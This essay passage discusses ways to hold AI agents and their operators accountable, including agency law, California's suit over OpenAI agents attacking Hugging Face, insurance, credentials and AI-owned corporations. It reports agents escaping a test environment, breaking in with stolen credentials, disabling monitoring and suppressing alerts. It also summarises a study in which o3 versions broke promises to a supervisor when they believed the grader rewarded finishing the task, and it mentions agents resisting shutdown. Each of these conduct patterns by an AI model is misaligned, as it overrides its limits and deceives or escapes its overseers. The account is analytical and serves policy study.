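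In 1249 Louis IX of France invaded Egypt. The sultan, al-Salih Ayyub, died during the war, but his Mamluks defeated the French and captured Louis. The new sultan, Turanshah, threatened to remove senior Mamluk officers, and in May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years and took over the buying and training of new recruits.

In some ways the Mamluks resemble AI agents more than the Marcher lords do. Their masters chose them and trained them for a purpose, whereas most lords inherited their position. The sultan's orders also reached them easily, and they obeyed those orders for years. They are therefore the better comparison for an operator that has come to depend on agents inside its own organisation. They are less relevant to a court trying to reach an agent outside its jurisdiction, which is closer to the problem English kings had in the March.

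The coup is only one case. Muslim rulers had used slave soldiers since the ninth century, so a historian judging the risk of the practice would also have to count the armies that stayed loyal. But the coup does cast doubt on one safeguard, the lack of heirs, which had helped English kings control Durham but did not stop the Mamluks in Egypt from acting together during their own lifetimes.

Turanshah gave dangerous men a reason to overthrow him, as Edward II did with Roger Mortimer. Edward had at least locked Mortimer up, but Turanshah threatened officers who still commanded his army.

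## Constraining AI agents through what they or their operators can lose

### Who bears the loss

When a court makes an operator pay for what an AI agent did, the agent loses nothing. An early case involved a much simpler program than today's agents. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, and the airline refused to honour it. When the customer went to a civil tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives told people, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, report that the tribunal rejected this defence. The airline bore the loss, and the chatbot could have gone on making the same mistake until somebody corrected it or took it down.

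According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the person responsible for an agent is liable for what it does but absent when it acts, and no penalty affects the agent. That person also has to answer for any further agents it creates. The earl of Hereford was in a similar position in 1291, but he could at least arrest the men he blamed, and his other officers would have heard about the arrests.

A penalty on an operator changes an AI agent only if the operator then retrains it, limits what it can do or withdraws it. The earlier model of deterrence can include this step. In that model, a lord compared his gain with p × E, the chance of losing his property multiplied by its value. Here the operator decides how careful to be. Let c be the yearly cost of safeguards, q the chance that the agent does serious harm in a year without them, and r the chance with them. E is now what the operator would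 lose, and p is the chance that it has to pay once the harm has happened. The operator gains by paying for safeguards when

p × E × (q − r) > c

Suppose an agent earns its operator £300,000 a year. Safeguards costing £200,000 a year would cut the chance of serious harm from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and p is 0.3. If the operator could lose £10 million, the safeguards would save it an average of £240,000 a year (0.3 × £10 million × 0.08), so it pays for them. If it could lose only £4 million, the saving falls to £96,000, less than the safeguards cost, so it doesn't buy them. The table gives the operator's average yearly profit after penalties for each choice.

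| What the operator can lose | No safeguards | Safeguards | Agent withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 million | £180,000 | £76,000 | £0 |
| £10 million | £0 | £40,000 | £0 |
| £50 million | Loss of £1.2 million | Loss of £200,000 | £0 |

As the possible loss rises, an operator running an agent without safeguards first adds them and then withdraws the agent. But suppose a small company owns only £4 million and runs an agent that could do £10 million of damage. It will still skip the safeguards, because it can lose at most £4 million.

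### Whether agency law fits

Courts already have rules about when one person pays for what another did on his behalf. Under American agency law, as Kolt sets it out, a principal is liable for harm his agent does within the authority he gave, or that he approves afterwards. He is also liable if he was careless in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Employers are similarly liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the test for employers' liability is whether the employer controlled how the work was done as well as its result.

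*A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues for applying these rules to AI because nobody can write a complete set of rules for AI agents in advance, whereas judges have adapted agency law to new situations for centuries. For example, a man hired to move furniture might hit someone's car on his way to buy packing tape, which he needs for the job, and a lottery ticket, which he doesn't. Courts have decided many cases like this, and they could decide similar ones about software.

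Under this proposal, an AI agent's "job" would depend on the user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The user would be responsible for anything the agent did within that job, including crimes. If a user asked for a plane ticket and the agent kidnapped an airline executive's son to get one, the agent would have gone far outside its job, and a court would have to decide whether the user or the developer was responsible.

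American courts already have some law they could apply to AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) found few laws or rulings that mention AI agents by name. But a federal electronic signatures law from 2000 covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The contracts these programs sign can be binding.

Kolt is less confident, because agency law developed around human beings. People respond to bonuses and fines because they want money. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". He adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty. A customer-service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case has no private interest in the mistake, so a bonus for loyalty would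 not prevent it.

Kolt has similar doubts about monitoring and enforcement. People cannot keep up with large numbers of fast agents, and they are poorly placed to check a system they use because it outperforms them. Other AI agents could do the checking, but they can fail in the same ways. A principal can dismiss a human agent, and a court can fine or imprison that agent. An operator can shut down an AI agent, but doing so is very expensive if a business depends on it, and a capable agent might resist.

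Agency law could reward carelessness, because a principal is usually less likely to be liable for an agent who works independently. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warned that operators could therefore avoid liability by failing to control their programs. Kolt would look instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

It may also be unclear who the principal is. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the companies that train and host a model, the developers who build on it and the people who use it all shape what an agent does. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that existing agency law cannot deal with what she calls shadow principals, though she would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

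Hyperdimensional's view that users should be responsible for their agents is compatible with Kolt's doubt that penalties can influence the agents themselves. The two sources are harder to reconcile on which person should pay penalties. The model above supports Kolt's answer, because a penalty is useful only if it falls on someone who can buy safeguards. A person using an agent to book a flight, for example, cannot retrain it.

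Desai and Riedl think Kolt is wrong to look for ways to punish software. They would use agency law to identify harms and engineering to prevent them. Much of online commerce already runs through APIs, which let one program make requests of another. A shop's API might accept an order but refuse a request to change the item's price, whatever the agent was trying to do. Desai and Riedl also want developers to train agents in the duty of loyalty, including how to handle conflicts of interest. This approach works better for agents that use APIs as intended than for those that look for ways around them, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

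European law is moving towards making producers pay even if they were careful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a directive that member states must put into national law by December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes the producer liable for defects, including those that arise from learning after release. If the producer does not hand over technical evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes the product was defective. This presumption raises p in the model, because an operator can no longer improve its chances by withholding its records.

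### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". It relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the court may never have to decide whether the software was OpenAI's agent in the legal sense.

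Agency law generally holds principals liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and Kolt questioned whether that limit makes sense for AI agents that behave unpredictably. In its complaint, California avoids this difficulty by focusing on OpenAI's conduct. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also says that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed some safeguards for these experiments. On this argument, OpenAI could be liable without having predicted that its agents would attack Hugging Face in particular.

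The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. It says the company has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than material it had already published.

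OpenAI's spokesman said the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The company also said the incident had not affected its customers' data.

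The fines might be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair-competition law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement about safety. California also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the practices.

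The state is also seeking orders that would make OpenAI change how it works, and these may matter more than the fines. In the worked example, the operator with £4 million at stake preferred to do without safeguards. A court could order it to install them without finding a penalty large enough to persuade it. But somebody would then have to check that the operator had obeyed, and OpenAI's own monitoring has not always worked. Boone reports that in October the company disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

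On 22 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, defended the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". No court had ruled on the state's claims when The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported his remarks the next day.

### Deposits, insurance and spending limits

A fine is of little use if the operator cannot pay it. A government could require operators to set money aside or buy insurance, and operators can limit what their agents spend. The table shows how each arrangement might work.

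| Arrangement | Who holds the asset | What triggers the loss | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A regulator, court or other third party holds the operator's money | The operator or its agent breaks a stated condition | The holder, or a court if the operator objects |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer holds the money for claims | Someone the agent has harmed makes a valid claim | The insurer, or a court if the two sides disagree |
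| Spending limit | The operator keeps its money in an account the agent can use | A payment within the limit spends the money; a payment above it fails | The operator sets the limit, and the payment company applies it |

A deposit resembles one of Henry VII's recognizances, except that the operator hands over the money at the start. The holder doesn't have to find the operator or its property later, which helps if the operator might disappear or move abroad. But the two sides have to agree in advance on what counts as a breach.

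On some computer networks, software decides when someone loses a deposit. People who help to run Ethereum, for instance, lock up some of its currency, and the network destroys part of that deposit if they sign two conflicting records. A program can detect conflicting signatures much more easily than it could judge whether an agent had deceived a customer, so a person would still need to decide disputes over most deposits for AI agents.

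Compulsory insurance works better for a small operator that cannot afford a large deposit. Suppose the law required the company with £4 million to carry £10 million of cover, as many countries require drivers to insure their cars. The insurer would expect to pay out an average of £300,000 a year without safeguards (0.3 × £10 million × 0.1) and £60,000 with them. If premiums reflected that difference, spending £200,000 on safeguards would save the company £240,000 in premiums, so it would install them.

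This depends on the insurer being able to tell whether the safeguards exist and work. If it charges every operator the same price, the company saves £200,000 by leaving them out, and the insurer pays for the extra accidents. Insurers set prices for drivers from long records of past accidents, but a new kind of agent has no such record. Until it has one, an insurer would have to inspect the operator's safeguards.

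A spending limit caps what an agent can waste, though it punishes nobody. Desai and Riedl mention the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's worry that an agent told to order from Domino's might buy a thousand pizzas. A $50 limit on its account would prevent that. The same limit would not have helped a *Washington Post* columnist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs in 2025. It also would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

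Payment companies are building systems that could apply such limits. Chaffer's *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* describes Mastercard's plan for tokens that identify a shopping agent and show what it may do, and a Visa standard for agents that customers and shops can trust. In Chaffer's wider scheme, an agent's credentials would state the purposes and limits of its authority, and how to revoke it.

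Roman law had an older way of limiting what a person risked by acting through someone else. A master could let a slave run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that how far the master was liable for the slave's dealings depended on what he had authorised. Many slaves hoped to buy their freedom out of the fund, so they had a reason to look after it. An AI agent has no such reason to look after its spending account unless its developers give it one.

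### Access to computers, payments and identity

An agent that owns nothing still needs a computer to run on. Most agents also need accounts on the sites they use and a way to pay. Whoever supplies these can withdraw them, much as the landowner in the first section could stop his bailiff's wages. This works even if the agent does not care about losing access, because it cannot continue the task without it. Suppliers have less power over agents on decentralised networks, where no single company controls the computers.

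Chaffer calls this control "bottleneck power". His example is Comet, a browser made by Perplexity, with an AI agent that searches for products and buys them on Amazon. In November 2025 Amazon went to a federal court in California to keep the agent out. It said Comet had posed as a human customer using Google Chrome and got around Amazon's attempts to block automated programs. Perplexity replied that the agent was the customer's authorised representative and that Amazon was bullying a competitor.

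Chaffer thinks agents should have to identify themselves, but he does not want large platforms to have complete control over them. If they had it, a shop could shut out an agent that was comparing its prices with a rival's. The customer should decide whom the agent acts for, and the platform should decide where it may go. An operator or regulator that relies on Amazon to stop a dangerous agent is also relying on the judgement of a company with its own commercial interests.

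A supplier must be able to recognise an agent to cut off the right one. Kolt describes a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues for identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, along with live monitoring and records of what each agent does. Chaffer's version, "Know Your Agent", borrows from the rules that make banks check their customers' identities. Each agent would carry a credential that others could check to see who had authorised it and for what, and a record of its actions would show whether it had stayed within that authority. Courts could use the same credential for the "thin" identification that Arbel and colleagues want.

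However, revoking one agent's credential may not stop the other agents that work with it. *Law at the Speed of AI* uses "collection" for an agent together with all the agents that act under authority derived from it. If each has its own account, a supplier has to find and close every account. It would be simpler for every credential in a collection to depend on the first agent's credential, so that all of them stopped working when the operator cancelled that one. But this would only work if suppliers refused to deal with agents that had no credentials. Otherwise, an agent could pass itself off as a human customer, as Amazon says Comet did.

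Cutting off access can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A payment company that suspends an operator's account may stop a hundred useful agents along with the dangerous one. In 1292 Edward I's council protected the countess of Gloucester's rights in Glamorgan because she had done nothing wrong.

### Letting AI systems own property

Arbel and colleagues would give AI systems property of their own, so that courts had something to take. They propose a new kind of legal body run by AI systems, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, which could own property, make contracts and take part in lawsuits. Two of the three, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, have also written a broader case for AI rights. Desai and Riedl summarise it as arguing that AI with general human abilities will arrive soon, and that the law should then treat it as it treats people.

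The proposal relies on the fact that AI systems need computing power, whatever their goals are. If an A-corp owned the computing power, the AI systems that controlled the A-corp could use it. They would avoid sharing control with a system that had different goals, because that system would use the computing power for something else. Systems with the same goals would therefore tend to group together. A court would not have to work out which of a hundred copies had caused some harm, because all hundred would lose if it took the computing power they shared.

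Suppose an A-corp has £2 million worth of computing power and a 0.3 chance of losing it if it carries out a harmful scheme. Under the original model, it would reject any scheme worth less than £600,000. If it moved half its computers to a country that ignored the court's orders, only £1 million would be at risk, and it would reject only schemes worth less than £300,000. Like a Marcher lord, the A-corp would have only part of its property within easy reach. To prevent this, someone would have to stop A-corps from moving their wealth to such places.

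Kolt sees a different danger, which is that an agent with its own money to protect has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else. A customer's agent that belonged to an A-corp, for example, might prefer a supplier that paid the A-corp a commission. Oliver pointed out that this would create the conflicts that agency law exists to control. Kolt also warns that teaching agents to value their own freedom, so that they would fear losing it, would give them a reason to resist being shut down.

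Desai and Riedl object that legal personhood could protect the people behind an agent from liability. Air Canada tried to shift the blame onto its chatbot, and an A-corp would give future operators a better chance of succeeding. A company could put its riskiest work into an A-corp with very little money, and if that work caused great harm, the victims could take only the A-corp's few assets. To prevent this, the law could require each A-corp to have a minimum amount of money, or keep the human operator liable as well.

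Ordinary corporations show that the law can create an entity that owns property and make it pay, though *Operational Agency* notes a continuing debate over whether fines deter entities "without bodies to incarcerate or souls to condemn". When fines do deter a company, it is partly because its owners and managers want to keep their money and jobs. An A-corp might have no such people, so Arbel and colleagues have to assume that its AI systems would value the computing power for the sake of their goals, and that those goals would last long enough for the threat of a lawsuit to matter.

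O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that the law could also place duties on AI agents without giving them property, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. They expect future agents to be able to identify the relevant law, follow changes to it and ask for help in difficult cases. Such an agent would obey because its developers had trained it to, so it would not need anything to lose. But if the training failed, a court would have to turn back to the operator, because the agent would have no property to take.

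### Whether models respond to stakes

There is some evidence that AI models change their behaviour according to what they expect to gain, at least during training. In July 2026, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied what they called reward-seeking. Companies train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may then learn to do whatever it thinks will score well, even if its developers want something else.

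It is hard to tell whether a model is seeking reward or doing what its developers want, because a good grader usually rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore gave two copies of the same model false beliefs about the grader by training them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The researchers used documents rather than a direct instruction because a model might not believe the instruction, or might recognise it as a test.

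Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. A version from late in the run broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Further training had made the model's choice depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

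Tests of coding style gave a similar result. Across fourteen sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely, such as whether to use double quotation marks. When the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader, training made little difference. The researchers also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat for higher scores. It was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original.

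The fall from 87 to 9 per cent looks like deterrence, since a model that expected a lower score for breaking its promise usually kept it. But the model stood to lose only a training score, not money or computing power, so the study supports A-corps only weakly. The study also used unfinished versions of a model, and the researchers suspected that the documents made them somewhat more honest simply by mentioning honesty so often. The result fits Lemley and Casey's point that a penalty affects a robot only if it is part of what the robot is trying to maximise.

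The agents that attacked Hugging Face may have done so for a similar reason. Hugging Face concluded that they had broken in to find the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR's investigators thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring it. Both explanations connect the attack to the agents' scores. A fine on OpenAI could affect agents like these if it led the company to change what it rewarded in training.

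For a model of this kind, the most useful thing to threaten may be its score, which the developer controls. But the threat works only while the model thinks that someone is grading it. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a model after training as a grader, so an operator could keep up some pressure then. They warn, though, that a model may please its graders only to protect some other goal. Such a model would have no reason to keep pleasing them once they could no longer affect that goal.
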